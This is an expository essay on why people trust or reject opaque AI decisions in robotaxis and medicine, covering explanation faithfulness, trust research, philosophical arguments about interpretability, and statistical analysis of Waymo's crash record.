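# Human Acceptance of Opaque AI Decisions in Driving and Other Safety-Critical Settings

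## Opaque systems, surprising decisions and the meaning of trust

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make decisions that lives depend on. Passengers and patients cannot fully explain how a particular decision was made, and sometimes the engineers who built the system cannot either. Driverless cars are the main example. In March 2026 Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, had about 3,000 cars on American roads giving roughly half a million rides a week, according to its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, on the podcast Cheeky Pint. Most of those cars work as robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers. Pilots, air traffic controllers and doctors also act on machine advice. Psychologists, engineers, philosophers and lawyers have studied how people respond to it.

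A system is opaque, or a black box, when people cannot follow how it gets from input to decision in terms they understand. A decision is counterintuitive when it looks wrong or pointless to a competent observer at the time, whether or not it is right. Most decisions of an opaque system, such as stopping at a red light, are unremarkable, and observers don't question them. Opacity becomes a problem when the system does something odd, because an observer who suspects a mistake has no easy way to check.

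### Where opacity comes from

Some systems are opaque because a company keeps its software and driving logs private, to protect a trade secret or avoid embarrassment. A regulator or court can end this by ordering disclosure, but disclosure does little for people without the expertise to use it. Few passengers could read the code of an ordinary cruise control, though they can rely on experts who understand it, as people do with bridges and medicines.

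The complexity of learned models is harder to get around. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, is a long chain of arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable values. Instead of writing its rules, engineers run a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts these values until the outputs match recorded examples or score well in simulation. The trained values may together amount to a rule such as "slow down near parked cars when children are about", but no line of code contains it. An engineer can print out every value and still be unable to explain a particular swerve. The company's engineers face only this complexity, while a robotaxi passenger usually also faces secrecy and a lack of expertise.

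### Interpretability, explanation and faithfulness

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how the system itself reaches its decisions. An after-the-fact explanation comes from something other than the process that made the decision, such as a second program that displays "slowing for a pedestrian" on a screen. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) notes that some researchers treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms, while others follow the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in separating models built for people to inspect from extra models that explain an existing black box.

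A faithful explanation identifies what actually caused a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Their example is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations what a good explanation sounds like, though nothing in that training ties its sentences to the model's actual reasons. They suggest that the worst case may be one in which a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation of it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the same problem in current language models, whose fluent explanations can leave out the computations that influenced the output.

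Nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, a person who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. One test, called erasure, is to delete the part of the input that the explanation names and see whether the decision changes. An engineer could remove the pedestrian from a recorded driving scene and run the car's software again. If the car still brakes, the explanation "slowing for a pedestrian" was at best incomplete.

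According to the same paper, the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing. Researchers once made that claim about attention, a component of language models, and later work cast doubt on it. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights sensible-looking words when its answer is right and stray punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions without learning anything about its reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness is better treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to help must omit some of what the model does.

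Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) found in *What Did My Car Say?* that wrong explanations lowered people's ratings of a simulated car's driving ability, even though the driving was identical.

### From sensors to steering

A Waymo car carries three main kinds of sensor. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar, which measures distance with laser light, captures precise three-dimensional shape. Cameras capture colour and writing, such as traffic lights and street signs, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Onboard software turns these readings into driving decisions in real time. Dolgov describes an encoder that condenses the readings and a decoder that works out how to drive. The output is a trajectory, or planned path, which an interface to the vehicle converts into steering and braking.

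Engineers disagree about how to divide this work. In a modular design, separate components locate the car, recognise objects and plan the motion, and each passes its result to the next in a form people can read, such as a list of nearby objects and their positions. This makes it easier to find where a decision went wrong than why. After a collision with a cyclist, for example, an investigator can check whether the cyclist was on the list. If so, the fault lies later, in the prediction of the cyclist's path or in the plan. If not, the recogniser missed the cyclist, and the investigator may not learn why, since the recogniser is often a neural network too.

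An end-to-end design replaces the chain with one network that turns raw sensor data into driving commands. Training adjusts all its layers together, so the signals between them take whatever form serves the final task, and there may be no object list to inspect. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes such systems as simple but identifies lack of interpretability as their particular difficulty. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) observes that the handcrafted interfaces and rules in modular systems often fail in complex or rare situations. The same survey presents models that reason partly in language as more interpretable, though a driving model's written reasons, like any other model's, may not reflect how it reached its decision.

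In practice, many designs fall in between. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes several that are trained as a whole but also produce intermediate outputs people can inspect. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) places the company's system in this middle ground, with a network that uses both learned numerical codes and explicit representations of objects and road layouts. A separate layer then checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Such a check can stop a bad plan even if no one understands the planner, but it does not show why the planner proposed it. Waymo also says the checking layer is itself AI-based.

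Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies pursuing end-to-end networks, and notes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour Waymo because of its head start. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes the whole industry as moving toward end-to-end designs, in which case the difference between Waymo and these companies would be one of degree.

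### When the right decision looks wrong

Dolgov told Cheeky Pint about a decision that puzzled even him. A bus had stopped partly across the lane at an intersection in San Francisco. As the Waymo car edged around it, the software registered a pedestrian on the far side of the bus, and the car slowed and swung wider. A moment later a pedestrian walked out. When Dolgov read the log afterwards, he could not believe it, because none of the sensors can see through a bus. Laser pulses had bounced under the bus and returned a faint, noisy trace of moving feet. A passenger would have seen no reason for the car to slow until the pedestrian appeared.

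Often no pedestrian appears, but the decision to brake can still be right. In an invented example, a car approaches a half-hidden shape beside a parked van, and its software estimates a 3 percent chance that the shape is a child about to step out. Suppose a collision would cause 1,000 units of harm, while braking hard always prevents the collision but causes 5 units, including the jolt to the passenger and the risk from the car behind.

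| | Cost of one encounter | Cost of 100 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.03 × 1,000 = 30 (expected) | 3,000 (expected) |
| Brake hard | 5 | 500 |

Braking is clearly right. It would be right at any probability above 0.5 percent, where the expected harm of driving on equals the 5 units of harm from braking. At 3 percent, it would still be right if it prevented only half the expected harm, averting 15 units while causing 5. Yet in 97 of 100 such stops no child steps out, and the passenger experiences a violent stop that prevents no harm.

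Experience corrects the impression slowly. After ten of these stops, a passenger has about a 74 percent chance (0.97^10) of never having seen a child emerge. Ten stops in a badly tuned car that brakes for shadows would look exactly the same to the passenger. To tell the two cars apart, a passenger would need many more stops than one person is likely to experience, or evidence from outside the car.

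The arithmetic in the example is easy to follow, but the 3 percent is not, because in a real car that figure would come from a learned model. An end-to-end network may contain no explicit figure. A similar event occurred in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), a child came out from behind a tall SUV, and a Waymo car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child. That car braked when the child began to appear, whereas the car in the example brakes because a child might be there.

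### Trust, reliance and acceptance

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable to a system because one expects it to perform well. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review still cited for its definition of trust, stresses that this attitude arises only where the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's decision or leaving it in control. Acceptance is broader and covers willingness to use a system or to allow its use nearby. For example, a cyclist who shares a lane with robotaxis may accept them or campaign against them without ever riding in one.

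Trust influences whether people rely on a system, but does not determine it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated controller but have no time to switch it on, and people also weigh their confidence in their own skill. Conversely, Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that a person may distrust a system and have to rely on it anyway. In interviews with students, *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found that they trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI. A survey in which most people express distrust of driverless cars is therefore weak evidence about how many will ride in one.

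Calibrated trust matches how reliable a system is in the situation at hand. Lee and See represent it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability. Overtrust lies above the line. In their examples, an Airbus A320 crew left the autopilot in control as it crashed the aircraft, and the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust lies below the line, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Good calibration must also be specific to the conditions, so a passenger might reasonably trust a car on a dry afternoon and doubt the same car in a snowstorm.

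Two errors of reliance recur in the research. Overreliance means following a system when it is wrong. Algorithm aversion means choosing a human's judgement over a better-performing algorithm's, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Both are hard to measure because many experiments only count how often people follow the machine. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers use this count to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, although the concepts differ. Raees and Papangelis add that someone who always follows a very accurate system will do well without ever distinguishing good advice from bad. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, 20 used novices.

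Lee and See also say that people base their trust in a system on its performance (what it has done), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers made it). Opacity hides most of the process. They argue that people rely on trust when full understanding is impractical, so opacity alone need not prevent it. But they also cite research suggesting that trust with a single basis is fragile, so trust in a car based only on its record might be fragile too. That research concerned trust between people, and whether it applies to machines is an empirical question.

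*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) shows that trust in AI varies with the system, the person and the context. In one survey it cites, of 48,340 people, respondents trusted AI more in healthcare than in human resources. A review of more than 500 studies put average trust at about 47 out of 100 in Spain and 80 in Malaysia, though differences in how people use rating scales may account for part of that gap. People also trust self-driving cars more for others than for themselves, so context matters even for a single machine. Evidence on whether interpretability raises trust is mixed. Some philosophers hold that only people can be trusted, but Everett and colleagues reply that people treat machines as things to trust anyway, and that this is worth studying however the word should be used.

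Three questions recur in the evidence. The first is when people accept a surprising decision, since a justified stop and a malfunction can feel the same to a passenger. The second is whether people want more explanation when a decision could do more harm or good. Everett and colleagues expect interpretability to matter more for a system that recommends parole than for one that draws pictures, but a person with a great deal to lose might care about little besides accuracy. Whether anyone is owed an explanation is a separate, moral question. The third is how trust changes when a system built for safety fails. A calibrated observer would lower their trust only as far as the failure changed their estimate of the system's reliability, and after millions of miles of driving, one crash may change that estimate very little.

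## Philosophical arguments about trusting a system nobody can explain

Philosophers who write about opaque systems mostly discuss medicine and criminal justice, where a machine gives advice and a person acts on it. Some argue that a good enough record of accuracy is sufficient reason to believe such a system. Others argue that people also need to understand it, but disagree about whether this is to guard against hidden errors, to treat the people affected fairly, or for some other reason. Much of the dispute also depends on the engineering question of whether models that people can understand have to be less accurate.

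### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that opacity has always been part of medicine, using aspirin and lithium as examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have given lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) describes London's position in order to oppose it.

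1. Where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful testing is a better guide to what works than a theory of why it works.
2. Medical knowledge of causes is patchy.
3. People can test the accuracy of an opaque system as carefully as they test a drug.
4. So doctors should prefer the more accurate system, opaque or not, for the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate.

London supports the claim about testing with examples of treatments that had persuasive explanations but did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early. A rule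 that preferred explicable treatments would have ranked these above lithium, and London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice".

One well-known case seems to count against London. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as safer than average, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the extra care kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home could have killed people. London replies that the network was right about who dies under usual treatment, and that the error would lie in using it to decide who needs treatment. This seems correct, but checking the network against hospital records would not have revealed the danger, because the low scores were accurate on those records. Somebody had to notice that the network lowered its risk estimate for patients with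 asthma.

*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) questions the comparison with drugs. Aspirin works the same way every year, whereas many algorithms change as they take in new data. The world can also change around an algorithm. In the paper's example, a toxic factory raises the risk of severe cancer in one zip code, and an algorithm rightly rates unclear scans from residents as high-risk. After the factory closes, the algorithm keeps rating them that way, and some patients have surgery they do not need. Nobody notices, because a surgeon who removes a tumour never learns whether it would have stayed harmless. Véliz and colleagues think that only a randomised trial would expose the overtreatment. London could accept this as a reason for repeated testing, and he does ask for continuing audits. The remaining dispute is whether the audits would catch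 such a change in time.

### Belief based on a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, base the case for reliability on reliabilism, a theory of knowledge. Under this theory, people have good reason for a belief if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if they cannot explain the process. Most people trust their memories for this reason. Durán and Jongsma call the same idea, applied to computers, computational reliabilism. In their example, a system calculates chemotherapy doses. If the system is reliable, hospital staff have good reason to believe that its next dose is right, even though none of them can follow the calculation.

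The staff still need some way to know that the system is reliable. Durán and Jongsma take four indicators from earlier work on computer simulations. Developers can compare the system's output with known solutions and experimental data, check whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of how they built the model, look at the record of past successes and failures, and ask experts. None of this requires anyone to follow the system's reasoning. The formal definition of reliability requires only that the next results of a reliable system are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable one that was right by luck. It sets no minimum level of reliability, and a chemotherapy calculator presumably needs a higher one than a program that recommends films.

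Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot take the place of reliability. Suppose a second program produces a heat map meant to show which patches of a skin photograph led a black box to diagnose melanoma. The doctor now needs a reason to believe the heat map, and if the second program is opaque too, the doctor has the same problem. This argument is strong against after-the-fact explanations but has little force against using a model simple enough to read, since the doctor then needs no second program.

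Véliz and colleagues noticed that Durán and Jongsma appear to contradict themselves, writing in one place that computational reliabilism does not require transparency and in another that transparency is necessary for reliability. Their reply, *Response to our reviewers* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021), presents computational reliabilism as an alternative to transparency and allows for further indicators, such as a measure of the system's uncertainty, but does not withdraw the statement that transparency is necessary for reliability.

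Durán and Jongsma argue that even when a system is reliable, a doctor may have good reason to believe its result but not to act on it. For example, an algorithm might predict that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others, equally concerned with safety, would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups accept the prediction but disagree about which risk to take. Véliz and colleagues add that an opaque system can hide such a choice. An algorithm that recommends a course of chemotherapy may have a built-in judgment about how much pain a longer life is worth, and the patient has no way to find out. Durán and Jongsma propose that the system rank several treatments and that the doctor and patient discuss them.

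### The case for models people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, is also suspicious of after-the-fact explanations but draws the opposite conclusion, that people should build models that don't need them.

1. An after-the-fact explanation must sometimes be wrong about the black box. If it were always right, people could use the explanation and throw the black box away.
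2. In high-stakes decisions, wrong explanations and hidden errors can do serious harm.
3. For most such decisions, someone can build an interpretable model that is just as accurate.
4. So people should use the interpretable model.

An explanation that matches the black box 90 percent of the time is wrong one time in ten, and the user cannot tell when. It can also match the outputs but give the wrong reason for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica imitated COMPAS with a simpler model that included race, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the simpler model could imitate COMPAS even if COMPAS did not use race.

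Rudin's main evidence that readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones also comes from COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A computer-generated list of three rules had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Using fewer factors also leaves less room for clerical error. If clerks get 1 percent of entries wrong, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130).

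As Rudin acknowledges, COMPAS is opaque because its maker keeps it secret, and its documentation suggests that people could read it if the maker published it. The three rules show that courts can do without COMPAS, but not that a short list of rules could replace a neural network that reads X-rays.

### Whether readable models have to be less accurate

London and Rudin's disagreement depends largely on whether a readable model can always match the accuracy of an opaque one. If it can, nobody has to choose between accuracy and understanding. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds military research, assumed that the two conflict when it launched a programme on explainable AI. Its announcement included a chart of accuracy falling as explainability rose, but Rudin points out that the chart had no data behind it and no units on its axes.

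There is a simple reason to expect some conflict. Training searches a family of models for the one that makes the fewest errors on a set of examples. If engineers restrict the search to short, readable models, the best of those cannot fit the examples better than the best of the whole family. The program that produced the three rules looks for the list with the lowest value of

error rate on the examples + λ × number of rules

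where λ is the price of adding a rule. At λ = 0.01, a rule has to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to earn its place. A higher price gives a shorter list and usually a worse fit.

A model that fits old examples very closely may do no better on new cases, which are what users care about. According to Rudin, simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data form a table of meaningful entries, such as age and number of arrests. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance on a fixed set of data differed by at most 1 percent. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct problems in the data, which made the predictions significantly more accurate.

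In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz say they know of no proof that there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They contrast this with the conflict between two statistical measures of fairness, which mathematicians have proved. A similar proof for the trade-off would be hard to construct because interpretability, unlike accuracy, has no precise definition. But they observe that Rudin's argument works best for data in tables, whereas machine learning brings its largest benefits with data such as images, where a single entry, such as a pixel, means little.

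Grote and Buchholz think some conflicts between accuracy and interpretability are easy to resolve. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is complex and opaque, but preferring accuracy is easy because its purpose is to predict and laboratories can check the shapes by experiment. Medical images are harder, since a doctor needs accurate diagnoses and also needs to know when to doubt them. Rudin claims that engineers can build "some forms of interpretability" into image systems without losing accuracy, a weaker claim than Rudin makes about tables. A network might, for instance, display a similar earlier scan to support a diagnosis, though how it measures similarity could remain obscure. Rudin's argument that interpretability need not reduce accuracy is strong for tables but unsettled for images and other raw sensor data.

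### What doctors do with an accurate answer

Hatherley and colleagues argue that even if interpretable models are less accurate, they could still be better for patients. Patients benefit from a diagnosis only if a doctor interprets it properly and acts on it, and the research they cite suggests that people are more likely to reject an algorithm's advice when they find it opaque. Some pathologists in one study did not need great accuracy, because they wanted the system to point out suspicious areas that they would then examine themselves.

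Some invented numbers show how the argument could work. Suppose doctors alone are right in 80 percent of cases. An opaque system is right in 95 percent, but doctors follow it only half the time, so they are right in 87.5 percent. A readable system is right in 90 percent, and doctors follow it nine times out of ten, so they are right in 89 percent. (This assumes that doctors are equally likely to follow correct and incorrect advice.) If training persuaded doctors to follow the opaque system more than 60 percent of the time, they would be right more often with it than with the readable one.

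London has a good reply, because the trials he wants would compare medical systems with standard care and measure patient outcomes, so they would already count the effect of doctors who ignore good advice. Hatherley and colleagues accept that opaque systems could bring large benefits and object only to giving accuracy priority everywhere. The two positions are closer than the talk of lethal prejudice suggests. The advantage of readable systems is also uncertain. Grote and Buchholz describe experiments in which participants with a readable model failed to correct its mistakes or became overconfident in it, although most of the participants were not experts.

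### Intellectual debt

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain says people take on "intellectual debt" when they use an answer that works and put off finding out why. This can be sensible, and researchers did eventually explain how aspirin works. Zittrain worries about many such debts at once, because opaque systems can interact in ways that tests of one system at a time would miss. Twenty systems form 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations. Engineers who don't understand the systems have to search for the combinations that cause trouble, instead of predicting which ones are likely to.

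Opaque systems may help researchers build models that are easier to explain. Grote and Buchholz suggest that complex models could make the first breakthrough and that researchers could later train simpler ones to imitate them, although nobody has yet tried this with AlphaFold. Someone would have to pay for that work, however, and the owner of a system that already performs well has little reason to.

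### A right to an explanation

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from the people subject to a decision. In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model to rate schoolteachers and used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who were fired could find no one to explain why. Vredenburgh's argument implies that the teachers had grounds for complaint even if the ratings were accurate.

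Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanations because they have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which requires being able to influence the rules they live under, plan around them and challenge mistakes. On this view, an institution with power over people who cannot realistically avoid it is legitimate and fair only if they can do these things. Opaque decisions take this ability away, and explanations restore it without an excessive burden.

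A right to explanation is hard to satisfy because a short explanation may omit what a person needs, while a complete one may be expensive to produce and impossible to understand. Vredenburgh therefore narrows the right. Institutions owe people an account of the rules and the reasons for them, along with general information about how to get a better result, but not a full account of how each decision was reached. The Australian government, for example, tried to detect welfare overpayments by spreading people's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year. Anyone who knows that rule can see how it would give wrong results for someone who worked for only part of the year.

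Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases an explanation is superfluous, impossible to obtain or a poor way of securing what people need. Sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjust decision, but they think such cases are too rare to support a right. Vredenburgh's example of Kyle Behm counts in favour of such a right. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs and got none. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family, and a score alone would tell them little. Still, a competent auditor could have found the problem without explaining anything to Behm, and that is closer to Karlan and Kugelberg's view.

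Cordasco and Véliz argue that in some decisions nobody can list the criteria in advance, because working out what matters is part of the task. Requiring explanations that others can check would make these decisions worse, whether a human or a machine makes them. They conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to an explanation, though legality, fairness or trust may justify a detailed one in particular cases. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) argues that people may use opaque systems even in high-risk decisions as long as they can explain the final decision themselves, but that they should avoid AI that largely replaces their judgement and leaves them to check its output.

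### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics demand of machines what no person could provide. People often misunderstand their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates their argument before rejecting it:

1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
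2. If they are, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. So that concern is mistaken.

If transparency means a full account of how a decision came about, it is hard to deny that human decisions lack it, since no driver can report what happened in their brain before they braked. The argument that algorithms should therefore be held to no higher standard is weaker. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

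One reason to hold machines to a higher standard than human drivers is that human minds, though also opaque, are familiar. A driving examiner can license a learner after a short test because the learner shares ordinary human abilities. Someone who can merge and park will also know that a picture of a stop sign on an advertisement is not an order to stop. A machine could pass the same test and still stop for the picture. Another reason is that a flaw in shared software affects every car in the fleet at once, while one driver's bad habit endangers only the people near one car.

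A defender of Zerilli and colleagues could answer that both points are reasons to test machines more, not reasons to require explanations. That is right for flaws that testers think to look for, but less convincing for flaws like the one in the pneumonia network, which looked accurate on every available record. The case for demanding more transparency from machines than from people depends on how common such flaws are and whether inspection would find them.

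### Whether anyone can trust a machine

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by how people feel when they are let down. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who told the time by his regular habits, might have been disappointed if he had slept in one morning, but he would not have betrayed them. On this view, trust involves the possibility of betrayal, and only someone with obligations can betray. A car has none, so people can rely on it but cannot trust it.

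The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen rejects the view that only people can be trusted. For Nguyen, to trust something is to stop questioning it, as a climber does with a rope. A robotaxi passenger who no longer watches the road trusts the car in this sense. Trust defined as willingness to be vulnerable to a system also does not depend on the machine's motives.

Baier's distinction still helps us decide who must answer for a failure. Durán and Jongsma note that doctors remain responsible for using MRI scanners whose workings they cannot fully explain. A robotaxi passenger has no comparable role. The obligations belong to the company that built and runs the car and to the officials who allowed it on the road, and they are the ones who can betray someone's trust. Nguyen's kind of trust has its own danger. Véliz and colleagues warn that people tend to overestimate automated advice, and wonder whether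 transparency would give some protection.

### From the clinic to the road

At 30 mph a car travels about 22 feet in half a second, and nobody in the car or in front of it can weigh an explanation in that time. Most of Hatherley and colleagues' argument therefore doesn't apply to decisions made that quickly, because it depends on a clinician who interprets the output. A version of it still applies before the journey begins, because a safer car can't save lives if people refuse to ride in it or cities refuse to allow it.

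The gap that Durán and Jongsma find between believing a result and acting on it also disappears, because the car acts on its own prediction. Yet driving raises a disagreement like the one over the premature baby, about whether a car should brake early and often for nothing or wait for stronger evidence of a hazard. Engineers set this balance in advance, through training and testing, so there is time to explain it to the public and debate it.

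Vredenburgh's kind of explanation, which concerns general rules, suits robotaxis. Pedestrians cannot easily avoid the streets, and they have an interest in knowing how robotaxis respond to someone who steps off the kerb and how to complain when one drives badly. The fit is imperfect because braking does not involve judging a person, as firing a teacher does. For the same reason, the advice in *Accuracy is not all you need!* against replacing human judgement transfers poorly to driving, where it would rule out robotaxis however safe they were.

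Rudin's best evidence comes from tabular data, while a driverless car works from camera images and laser measurements. It would still make sense to follow one of Rudin's proposals and require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. For a car company, that could mean publishing how much worse, if at all, a more inspectable design drives.

London's argument applies best to driving because it concerns results. But patients can usually refuse a treatment, whereas a cyclist never agreed to share a lane with a robotaxi. The cyclist never agreed to share it with newly licensed teenagers either, so lack of consent alone doesn't rule out robotaxis. Something other than consent has to justify the risk. When weighing the burdens of a right, Vredenburgh uses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's test that a policy must be justifiable to each person it affects.

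A fleet can have a good average safety record and still fail this test. Suppose robotaxis cut a city's yearly road deaths from 100 to 60, while deaths among wheelchair users rise from two to six. Wheelchair users could object, and pointing to the lower total would not be an adequate reply. The company would have to publish the figures for wheelchair users separately, find out what the cars are getting wrong, and fix it. The last two steps are harder when nobody can explain the system.

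## What a crash record can prove without an explanation

If a good record is to replace an explanation, as both London, and Durán and Jongsma, propose, somebody has to measure the record. People can count crashes without understanding the driving software. But the crashes that matter most are rare, so even a very safe fleet has to drive a long way before the count is useful evidence of its safety.

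### How many miles a proof takes

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven.

Suppose a car has a probability F of a fatal failure in any given mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. If a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of getting that far, then a fleet that does get that far has shown, with 95 percent confidence, that it is no deadlier. Setting (1 − F)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

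n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for a tiny F, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F. With F at 1.09 in 100 million, n is about 275 million miles.

That figure assumes no deaths. After one death the fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim, and after two about 580 million. Even a fleet 20 percent safer than human drivers would probably fail the test, because it would average 2.4 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 9 percent chance of none.

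Showing that a fleet is 20 percent safer takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would kill about 124 people and the safer fleet about 99. Chance typically moves a count of 99 up or down by about 10 (its square root), so a gap of 25 is larger than chance would usually produce. Over 275 million miles, the expected counts are 3 deaths and 2.4, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20 percent improvement in injuries.

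Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo (2026) reports more than 4 million miles a week, enough to cover that distance in about 16 months. But the public was already sharing the road with Waymo's cars while they accumulated those miles, and 11 billion miles would still take Waymo more than 50 years.

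### Three crashes where human drivers would have had 58

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the vehicle. Waymo's data hub compares their crashes with the estimated crash rate of human drivers in the same areas. It reports 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, a 95 percent reduction. That implies about 58 such crashes at the human rate and 3 for Waymo. The city figures also total 3, with one crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, and earlier updates imply the same count.

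| Data through | Rider-only miles | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 38 | 3 |
| March 2026 | 220 million | 50 | 3 |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 58 | 3 |

The fleet added 100 million miles in six months with no new serious crashes. Human drivers would have had about 20 over that distance. The fleet's count for recent months could still rise slightly, because Waymo lists a crash's severity as unknown if it cannot get the police report in time (Waymo, 2025). The company uses police reports because the human benchmark is also based on them.

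With the same underlying risk, the fleet might by chance have had one serious crash or seven instead of three. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes how counts of rare, independent events vary by chance, a count of 3 is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true average from 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing by 58 gives 1 to 15 percent of the human rate, or 85 to 99 percent fewer serious crashes. This treats the 58 as exact, which it isn't, but the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for the human average to fall within the range.

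Deaths are harder to assess. Waymo does not publish fatal crashes separately because it says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its serious-injury category includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes it has classified were fatal. As a rough benchmark, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in the areas where Waymo operated, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, or about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. The rate is higher than 1.09 partly because a two-car crash that kills one person counts twice. If Waymo's true count is zero or one, its cars are less deadly than human drivers by a statistically significant margin, but chance could explain the gap if the count is two or three.

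Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who set off the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Simulation makes rare events easier to study, though engineers can only simulate the ones they know about.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Waymo builds its benchmark from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The benchmark for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, so San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 58 expected crashes but less than a third of the miles. If the San Francisco benchmark were double the true rate, correcting it would lower the expected total to about 42 and the overall reduction from 95 to 93 percent.

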